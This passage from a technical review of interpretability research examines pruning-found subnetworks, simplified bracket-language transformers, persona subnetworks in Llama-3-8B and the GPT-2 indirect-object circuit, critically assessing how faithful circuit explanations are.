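The target of the search probably matters most, since all the BERT searches had the same one. Fitting a mask to the model's outputs on familiar data does not constrain how the subnetwork behaves on unfamiliar data. If the mask is instead fitted to a desired behaviour, the result shows how far pruning can move the model towards that behaviour. Researchers who fit masks for the same model to two opposite behaviours should expect more varied subnetworks, whatever the full model normally does.

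Pretraining may also contribute. If some of BERT's heads already match repeated words before fine-tuning, any solution to MNLI could build on them. The question-formation models learned everything from sentences that both rules handled perfectly. MNLI includes some pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic, so the sparse BERT subnetworks that followed the heuristics lost some accuracy on it, while the linear subnetwork lost no accuracy on familiar sentences.

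The ablation method is a third possible cause. Setting a head's output to zero removes its average contribution as well as any information specific to the sentence. If that average normally makes one auxiliary more likely, zeroing the head can change the answer without removing any information about grammar. A search that rewards a particular answer can therefore select heads to remove because of this side effect. Mean ablation, used in the BERT experiments, keeps the average in place.

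The two findings may be compatible, because subnetworks for opposite rules can share heads. For example, applying either question rule requires locating the auxiliaries, and a common set of heads could do that while other heads select which auxiliary to move. Ahuja and colleagues publish a map of the heads that each of the three searches kept at step 15,000, but they don't quantify the overlap or compare repeated searches. If the two opposed subnetworks each kept about ten of the 48 heads, as the one fitted to the training data did, they would share about two by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest a common core like BERT's, and an overlap near zero would suggest separate mechanisms, as in the parity network.

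The matching experiment on BERT would train one mask over attention heads to reproduce the correct answers on HANS and another to reproduce the heuristics' answers, using mean ablation for both, and then compare the heads that each mask keeps. Liu and colleagues came closest to this with the masks they trained on HANS-type examples. But their masks acted on individual weights, so the same head could remain in both subnetworks and compute something different in each.

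## Bracket languages: when a simplified model generalises differently from the original

Researchers have used balanced brackets to compare transformers with simplified versions of themselves, and to test how much they can learn about a model's algorithm from its parts, because the correct procedure for checking brackets is simple and well known. Nobody has written down a complete procedure for judging whether one sentence entails another, so it is hard to say exactly what a pruned BERT has lost on that task.

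### Brackets and the stack

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets of one or more types. With round and square brackets, "[()]" is in the language and "([)]" is not. Like English sentences and computer code, these strings have parts nested inside other parts, and an opening bracket can be far from the bracket that closes it.

A program can process such a string with a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end. It adds every opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. The last item is always the bracket to close next, and the length of the list is the nesting depth. In "{[()]", the depth goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Only "{" is then left on the stack, so the only closing bracket allowed next is "}".

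A transformer can do the same job with two layers. In a construction designed by hand in 2021, the first layer calculates each position's depth by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. In the example, the final "]" is at depth 1, so it attends to "{".

### Simplified attention on familiar and unfamiliar strings

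In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The trained models resembled the hand-designed construction. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer and checked whether the models still made the same predictions.

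An attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ at the current position with a key vector $k_j$ at each earlier position, and attends most where the two match best. In these models, both vectors have 32 dimensions. One simplification used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept only the first $r$ of them. If the columns of $V_r$ are those directions, the comparison changes as follows:

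$$q_i\cdot k_j \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (V_r^\top q_i)\cdot(V_r^\top k_j)$$

Another simplification grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The researchers fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training strings. A third simplification, one-hot attention, needed no data. It put all the attention on the best-matching position, whereas the original model spread some over the others.

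| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Four SVD dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Faithful |
| Unfamiliar pattern | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

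A simplified model with four dimensions closely matches the original on familiar patterns but generalises worse to new ones. Clustering has the same effect. With one-hot attention, however, the simplified model does better than the original on deeply nested strings. The original sometimes attends most to the correct bracket but gives too much attention to others, whereas one-hot attention puts all the attention on the top-scoring bracket. Someone who studied only the one-hot version would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

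The errors suggest that the SVD version lost some information about exact depth. Whether the depth is odd or even is one of the strongest signals in the keys and queries, and the simplified models tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. For example, a model that tracked only odd and even depths could confuse "{" at depth 1 in "{[()]" with "(" at depth 3, and predict ")" instead of "}".

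The strings in the first row of the table, however, have at most 30 brackets, while those in the training set are often much longer, so this row is not quite a test on ordinary training data. Friedman and colleagues also drew fresh strings from the training distribution. Almost all of these had unfamiliar patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with unfamiliar patterns. The simplification was therefore less faithful even on strings from the training distribution, and the short, familiar strings had made it look better than it was. Only the strings with deeper nesting are clearly out-of-distribution.

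### Why important information can disappear

One possible cause is the data used to fit the simplification. The 1,000 training strings contain no brackets nested more than 10 deep, so SVD may drop directions that the model uses only for deeper brackets. If so, fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help.

It would help less if the model represents some important information only weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two facts about a list of zeros and ones. The easy one was the value of a particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly. But in a plot of its activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters that depended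 only on the easy fact. SVD ranks directions by variance, so it could discard the hard fact even though reporting it is half of the network's task.

Friedman and colleagues looked for similar gaps in a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified models matched the original more closely on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The match was not clearly worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

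The gaps were largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. One head was especially important for predicting repeated words. After its keys and queries were reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for these words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Simplifying the head therefore makes the model's copying look less general than it is.

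Friedman and colleagues found little or no such gap on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "turn thrice" into "TURN TURN TURN". There was no gap when a command contained a verb that had appeared only by itself in training, and a small one when the output was longer than in training.

### Solving brackets without a visible stack

A model's attention may not show how it handles brackets, even when the model hasn't been simplified. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied which attention patterns allow a two-layer transformer to solve a Dyck language. They use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component at a time.

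They began with models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. To predict perfectly at every length, such a model must satisfy what they call the balance condition: an opening bracket and its closing partner must cancel each other out in the second layer's attention output. The reason is that a completed pair should not affect what comes next. Suppose a pair instead leaves behind a vector $s$, and everything else in the string contributes $v$. If someone inserts the pair $\beta$ times, normalisation, which rescales the total to a fixed length, gives

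$$\frac{v+\beta s}{\lVert v+\beta s\rVert}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}\quad\text{as }\beta\to\infty.$$

The irrelevant pairs eventually drown out $v$, which encodes which bracket is still open. Wen and colleagues also proved that balance is sufficient for perfect prediction if the first layer represents the brackets distinctly and the following MLP layer is powerful enough.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that attends equally to every position. Suppose each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and its closing bracket contributes the negative of that vector. After "{[()]", the round and square brackets cancel out and only the vector for "{" remains, so the MLP layer can predict "}" without any attention head having to find the matching bracket. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest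 of the model, the model reached over 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training also produces varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random initialisations on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models they tested were at least 97% accurate on familiar kinds of string, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. They also compared pairs of models on one test string by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. The average was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

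The average fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, in one particular format. Much of the variety therefore seems to depend on the first layer's output, so the second layer's attention pattern is hard to interpret on its own.

Friedman and colleagues did find stack-like attention in their models, which had to handle 200 combinations of bracket type and depth (20 types at 10 depths) with only 32 dimensions. Attending to the correct bracket may be easier than keeping 200 cancelling vectors distinct in so few dimensions. Neither study tested this explanation.

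### What pruning can find in a random transformer

Wen and colleagues also proved that, for any transformer, a larger one with random weights can with high probability be pruned to behave almost exactly like it. The pruning only requires setting some of the larger transformer's individual weights to zero.

The random transformer needs four times as many layers as the target. It must also be wider, by an amount that depends on the target's size and grows slowly with the precision required. Its weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The theorem also limits the size of the target's weights and the size and length of the inputs, and it uses normalisation layers that pruning can switch off.

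The basic idea comes from *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020), which proved a similar result for simpler networks. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.3. Two random weights in a row multiply a signal by their product, which is within 0.01 of 0.3 about 1.2% of the time. With 500 such pairs, the chance that at least one comes this close is over 99%, and pruning can keep that pair and delete the others. A neuron between the two weights blocks negative signals, so the proof uses one pair for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Later proofs add up several products instead of relying on one. Twenty pairs have about a million possible sums, so the random network can be much smaller.

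These subnetworks also exist in practice. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model that reused one layer of random weights with a different mask each time. With pretrained word embeddings, it reached 98% of a trained transformer's BLEU score on one dataset and 92% on another. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) pruned randomly weighted GPT-2 models and found subnetworks that predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as trained models.

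Finding a mask over individual weights that produces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model already had that behaviour. If masking random weights can produce a good translator, a subnetwork that translates well could owe its ability to the mask. The theorem does not show that this happened in any particular study. It concerns random networks much larger than their targets, and it proves only that a suitable mask exists. Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general.

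Removing whole heads is less risky than removing single weights because there are far fewer heads to keep or remove. Malach and colleagues also proved that in a random network with one hidden layer, removing whole neurons is much less powerful than removing single weights. Removing neurons generally cannot make such a network approximate even one ordinary neuron unless the network or its weights are enormous.

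No such limit is known for the heads of a trained transformer, which already compute useful things. Suppose that, on some kind of sentence, one head adds 3 points to the score for "entailed" and another adds 2 points to the score for "not entailed", so the full model always answers "entailed". Switching off only the first head produces a subnetwork that always answers "not entailed", which the full model never did. A control with random weights would not reveal this problem.

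### Personality subnetworks in Llama-3-8B

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) pruned individual weights from Llama-3-8B and two larger models. They concluded that personas are already embedded in a model's weights as separate subnetworks. The personas they studied included characters from plays and television, a tendency to seek power or wealth, and the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types.

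For each persona $p$, they ran the model on a small set of example questions and answers and gave each weight a score:

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \times \text{average size of input } j \text{ on the examples for } p$$

They then kept the highest-scoring weights for each output of a layer and set the rest to zero. A variant for opposed personas, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting, favours weights whose inputs differ most between the two. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which Llama-3-8B gave the answer that fitted the persona.

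| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Characters in *Friends* | Characters in *The Merchant of Venice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 45.5 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 41.7 |
| Instructions plus retrieved examples | 52.5 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 45.8 |
| Pruning (best variant) | 60.5 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 71.5 | not reported | not reported |

Pruning clearly changed the model's answers, and by more than prompting did. But some of the role-playing figures are questionable. The paper gives the same prompting scores for Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B on all five sets of characters, so one model's scores were probably copied by mistake. Every score for *The Merchant of Venice* is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 questions.

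To show that the subnetworks are real mechanisms, Ye and colleagues restored the deleted weights in one place at a time. On a personality questionnaire, the unpruned Llama-3-8B came out as ENFJ, where J stands for "judging", a preference for planning. With the mask for INFP, where P stands for "perceiving", the model favoured perceiving over judging by 15 to 4. When they restored one MLP weight matrix in layer 3, it favoured judging by 13 to 6. When they instead restored an attention matrix in the first layer, the score was 17 to 2, still in favour of perceiving. Ye and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks are "causally effective pathways inside the model".

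The experiment shows that *deleting* the weights in layer 3 helped to produce the INFP answers, but not that the full model uses the remaining weights when it behaves like an INFP. The deleted weights may have been pushing the answers towards ENFJ, like the head that added 3 points to "entailed".

An advantage of the method is that it calculates its mask from average activations. This leaves much less room to build a new behaviour than learning a mask that produces the right answers would. *Persona-Pruner* (2026) does learn its masks, although it removes whole hidden units in the MLP layers instead of single weights.

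Ye and colleagues compared their masks with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning, but not with other masks of the same size. Deleting weights at random, or according to their scores on neutral text, would show how much any heavy pruning changes the answers. Testing the method on an invented persona that follows an arbitrary rule, such as agreeing only with questions that have an even number of words, would also help. If pruning could produce that persona too, its success with INFP would be weak evidence of what was already in the model.

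Testing whether the model uses a subnetwork requires intervening on the unpruned model. In Llama-2-13B, the masks for opposite traits differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. Researchers could prompt the unpruned model to answer as an introvert, then delete only the weights that the introvert mask keeps and the extravert mask removes. If the model uses those weights for introversion, its answers should become less introverted, while its extravert answers and general abilities should change little. Deleting the same number of other weights should have less effect.

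*Break It Down* (2023), a study of whether networks solve tasks by combining separate subroutines, includes several of these controls. It tests each subnetwork alone, tests the model with that subnetwork removed, and repeats the experiment on randomly initialised models. Some results did not differ significantly from those for the random models.

### When a simplification is still useful

A simplification can be useful without matching the original everywhere, provided that researchers test it on the kind of input they want to explain. One-hot attention reproduced the original bracket model's predictions on unfamiliar patterns, so it is reasonable to explain those predictions by the one bracket that receives the most attention. This explanation fails for deeper nesting, where the attention paid to other brackets matters.

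Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to research on the retina. Early experiments used simple images, such as bars and grids, which could not show that some cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Researchers discovered these cells later, using more natural images.

Researchers cannot test every unfamiliar input, so an explanation is most valuable when it lets them predict where a model will fail. Friedman and colleagues could not predict how their model would represent depths above 10, because they had not worked out in detail how its lower layers calculate depth.

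Wen and colleagues did better with the balance condition. They tested models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. As the condition predicts, models in which matched pairs cancelled less completely tended to be less accurate. They then added a training penalty for predictions that changed when matched pairs were added to the start of the string. With the penalty, the pairs cancelled more completely and accuracy on long strings improved. These models all had the fixed first layer, so it is less clear how well the condition predicts failures when a transformer learns both layers.

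## Indirect object identification: how a circuit is found and tested

Checking whether brackets balance has a simple, known procedure, but it is an artificial task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small performs a task from ordinary English with a procedure almost as simple. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". Researchers call it indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of the second clause.

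Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Each prompt contains one name once and another name twice, and the right answer is always the name that occurs once. To measure performance, they used the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For the example,

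$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}),$$

and the model considers "Mary" $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely as "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching needs a second prompt that resembles the original but lacks the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice. They could then run the original prompt with one head's output replaced with that head's output on the altered prompt.

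In an invented example, "Mary" has a logit of 18.0 and "John" 14.5 on the original prompt, a difference of 3.5. After the swap in head A, the logits are 16.7 and 15.1, a difference of 1.6. The swap therefore lowers the difference by 1.9, and the odds of "Mary" over "John" fall from about 33 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

The drop does not reveal how head A affects the answer. It might raise the logit of "Mary" directly, or it might change where a later head attends. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. To measure head A's direct effect on a receiver, such as a later head B, they proceed as follows:

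1. Run the model on the original and altered prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with head A's output from the altered prompt, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Record what head B would receive in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only what head B receives to the recorded value. Everything after head B recomputes.
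5. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Because the other heads cannot change in step 2, any change that reaches head B came from head A without passing through a third head. In the invented example, suppose patching the path from head A to the output lowers the logit difference by 0.1, while patching the path to head B's queries, which help determine where head B attends, lowers it by 1.7. Head A then affects the logit difference mainly by changing where head B attends. The separate effects need not add up to exactly 1.9, because later components can combine them non-linearly.

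### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and looked for heads that affect the logits directly. Three heads (L9.H6, L9.H9 and L10.H0), which they called name movers, clearly favoured the right name. These heads attend from the last word of the prompt to earlier names, with 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from heavy penalties when it is confidently wrong.

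Wang and colleagues then found four heads that affect the name movers' queries. These heads attend from the last word to the second "John". When the researchers patched the paths from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads normally steer the name movers' attention away from the subject, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads.

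The S-inhibition heads must get their information from what earlier heads have written at the second "John". Some of those earlier heads attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, "went", where previous-token heads have recorded that "John" came just before. This second route is an induction mechanism like the one Friedman and colleagues found in their code model, but here it marks a repeated name instead of predicting what comes next.

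| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
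| Name movers | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Together, the 26 heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the prompt, discard any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. The circuit uses each head only at particular token positions, so it includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

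The algorithm covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers made the model unable to do the task. The MLP layers' contribution remains unexplained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit $C$ against the full model $M$, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name prompts built from the same template. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not which name occurs twice. Write $F$ for the average logit difference. Faithfulness requires a small gap between the circuit and the model, and the gap was

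$$|F(M)-F(C)| = 0.46,$$

or 13% of 3.56. The circuit therefore achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness, which covers backup mechanisms too, requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the worst subsets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. By this harder test the circuit is clearly incomplete.

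Minimality guards against useless parts. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a noticeable difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

All 26 heads passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Judging circuits by faithfulness alone can favour a less accurate account of the model. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few weaker heads. The gap between this circuit and the model was only 0.1, smaller than for the full circuit, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

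### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads contributed more to the right answer than before, and one of the negative name movers switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Of the eight heads the researchers labelled backups, four behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four attend to the two names in various ways.

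This is a problem for any study that measures a component's importance by ablating it. The measured drop is what remains after the rest of the network has compensated. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the drop into its parts on the same task:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

In this equation, $H$ is the drop in the logit difference, and $D$ is what the removed heads contributed to it directly. $R$ is how much less heads like the negative name movers suppress the correct name, and $B$ is the net increase from all other heads and MLP layers. $N$ corrects for the model's final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads that retrieve the name from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from $B$ and 0.32 from $R$.

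Backup heads account for only part of the compensation. When the name movers are ablated, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less from the correct name's logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in GPT-2 small to the two negative heads.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, removing a roughly equal direct contribution from each. In a further test, they blocked much of the compensation by holding the suppression heads and the most responsive backup heads at their normal outputs.

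| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the logit difference rose slightly when these heads were ablated, so judged by ablation they would seem to do nothing useful. In the three largest, the logit difference fell by between a half and two thirds of the heads' lost contribution. Ablation therefore understated the heads' importance at every size, but less so in larger models.

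One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. The suppression heads normally take away 1.1 logits in the 410M model, about 25% of the logit difference, but only 0.2 logits in the 12B model, about 5%. Blocking only the backup heads at 12B increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88, so these heads are still active. However, Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to account for most of the positive response at 12B and only one at 1B. They suggest that some of the changes may cancel out when so many heads respond, but they did not test this.

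The evidence for this trend comes from one trained model of each size and a single templated task, although a second model family, OPT, showed a similar pattern. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found self-repair on ordinary text, but it was imperfect and varied from prompt to prompt.

It is unclear why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

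### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which paths to patch. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, so several groups have tried to automate this choice.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in place and works back from the output. At each component, it tries replacing one incoming edge's value with the value from an altered prompt. If $C$ is the current circuit and $C'$ is the circuit without that edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

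$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) < \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ limits how much mismatch with the model each edge removal can add, but it does not limit the total. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.0001, 10,000 removals that each add just under that amount could together add almost 1.

ACDC worked well on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. It kept 68 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had found. On indirect object identification, it tended to miss the negative name movers. This is expected if the search is set to preserve a high logit difference, because these heads lower that difference and removing them counts as an improvement. Even when the search used Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

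The same paper compared ACDC with adapted versions of two pruning methods, the head ranking of Michel and colleagues and the learned masks of Cao and colleagues. The researchers also ran all three on a network after resetting its trained weights, using a task of continuing repeated text. With zero ablation, both pruning methods could still find subnetworks that partly reproduced the target behaviour, which suggests they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist. Later methods learn a mask over all the edges at once.

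ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $s$, and $z'_u$ is its output on the altered prompt. The loss $L$ can be the negative logit difference, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input to $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

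The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the original value and the altered one, which is often untrue. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the effects of real patching and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$).

Attribution patching can miss an effect entirely. As an invented example, suppose the loss depends on a single number $a$ and equals $\max(0,\,2.5-a)$, with $a=5$ on the original prompt and $a=0$ on the altered one. Patching in the altered value raises the loss from 0 to 2.5. But the loss is flat at $a=5$, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect.

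Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Instead of using the gradient at the original prompt alone, it averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

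The symbols are:

- $z_u$ and $z'_u$: the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, as before
- $z$ and $z'$, without subscripts: the vectors that represent the tokens of the whole original prompt and the whole altered prompt
- $m$: the number of points, which Hanna and colleagues set to 5
- $k$: a counter that moves the blend from near the altered prompt ($k=1$) to the original prompt ($k=m$)
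- $L$: the loss when the model runs on the blended prompt
- $\partial/\partial z_v$: the gradient with respect to the input of $v$

In the invented case, the five points are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The slopes there are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. Multiplying this average by the change in $a$, −5, gives an estimate of 2.0, much closer to the true 2.5. Averaging also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as the loss. Plain attribution patching cannot use it, because the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, and so is its gradient.

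EAP-IG matched or beat attribution patching on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, but it only approximates the effects of patching. On indirect object identification, with the logit difference as the loss, its circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching effects exceeded 80%. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) still recommends EAP-IG as the default among the thirteen methods in its software library.

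All these methods return a list of important edges, and repeated searches can return different lists for the same behaviour. None of the methods identifies what a head does. Wang and colleagues ran separate tests on the name movers, which showed that these heads copy names.

### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues also tested the three-step algorithm on prompts unlike those they had used to find the circuit. If both names occur twice, discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. They created this situation by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The circuit analysis had correctly predicted a weakness,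 but the algorithm does not explain why the model still ranked the right name higher about three times out of four.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts, in which "Mary" occurs two or three times. The table shows average logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
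|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation procedure. Standard prompts repeat only "John", so in the original circuit the second "John" is the only token with a path into the duplicate-token heads. Ablation removes the matching path from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John" and always suppresses that name, which is the incorrect answer. In the full model, several of the same heads respond about equally to both repeated names.

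By labelling one token as the second mention of the subject, the researchers in effect gave the circuit part of the answer. The labels did no harm on standard prompts, so the problem appeared only on the new ones. Friedman and colleagues' one-hot attention similarly made their bracket model look better than it was.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the search on the new prompts. All 26 heads were important again, and path patching revealed no major new ones. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary", and another 10 from the third, brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% and 79% of the model's. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its heads and connections but not of the three-step algorithm.

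How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Two of the S-inhibition heads, L7.H3 and L7.H9, still attend mostly to the second "John" in the full model. A previous-token head, L2.H2, favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the mechanism to future work.

### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

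A circuit can also fail on individual prompts of the kind used to find it, and an average hides these failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the standard prompts on which the circuit and GPT-2 small disagree most. They paired each of 1,000 standard prompts with each of 1,000 three-name prompts. For each of the million pairs, they replaced the values of the ablated edges with those from the three-name prompt and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. The average was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64.

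In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them", and "Tiffany" was not among the circuit's top three. The ablated edges carried values from a prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" would naturally end that sentence, so information from the other prompt was evidently reaching the output through parts of the model outside the circuit. The circuit's top prediction was "them" in eight of the ten worst cases.

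uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when a prompt mentions a romantic object. Six of the ten worst cases do involve a kiss or a necklace, out of eight possible objects. But the four with a kiss all use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four cases involve a basketball. These ten cases are therefore thin evidence for a romantic pattern, although the paper reports more.

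The exact divergence values also warrant caution. In two of the ten cases, the reported divergence is above 13, which is hard to reconcile with the circuit and the model both ranking the right name first by more than a full logit. The cases in which the right name drops out of the circuit's top three are better evidence of failure.

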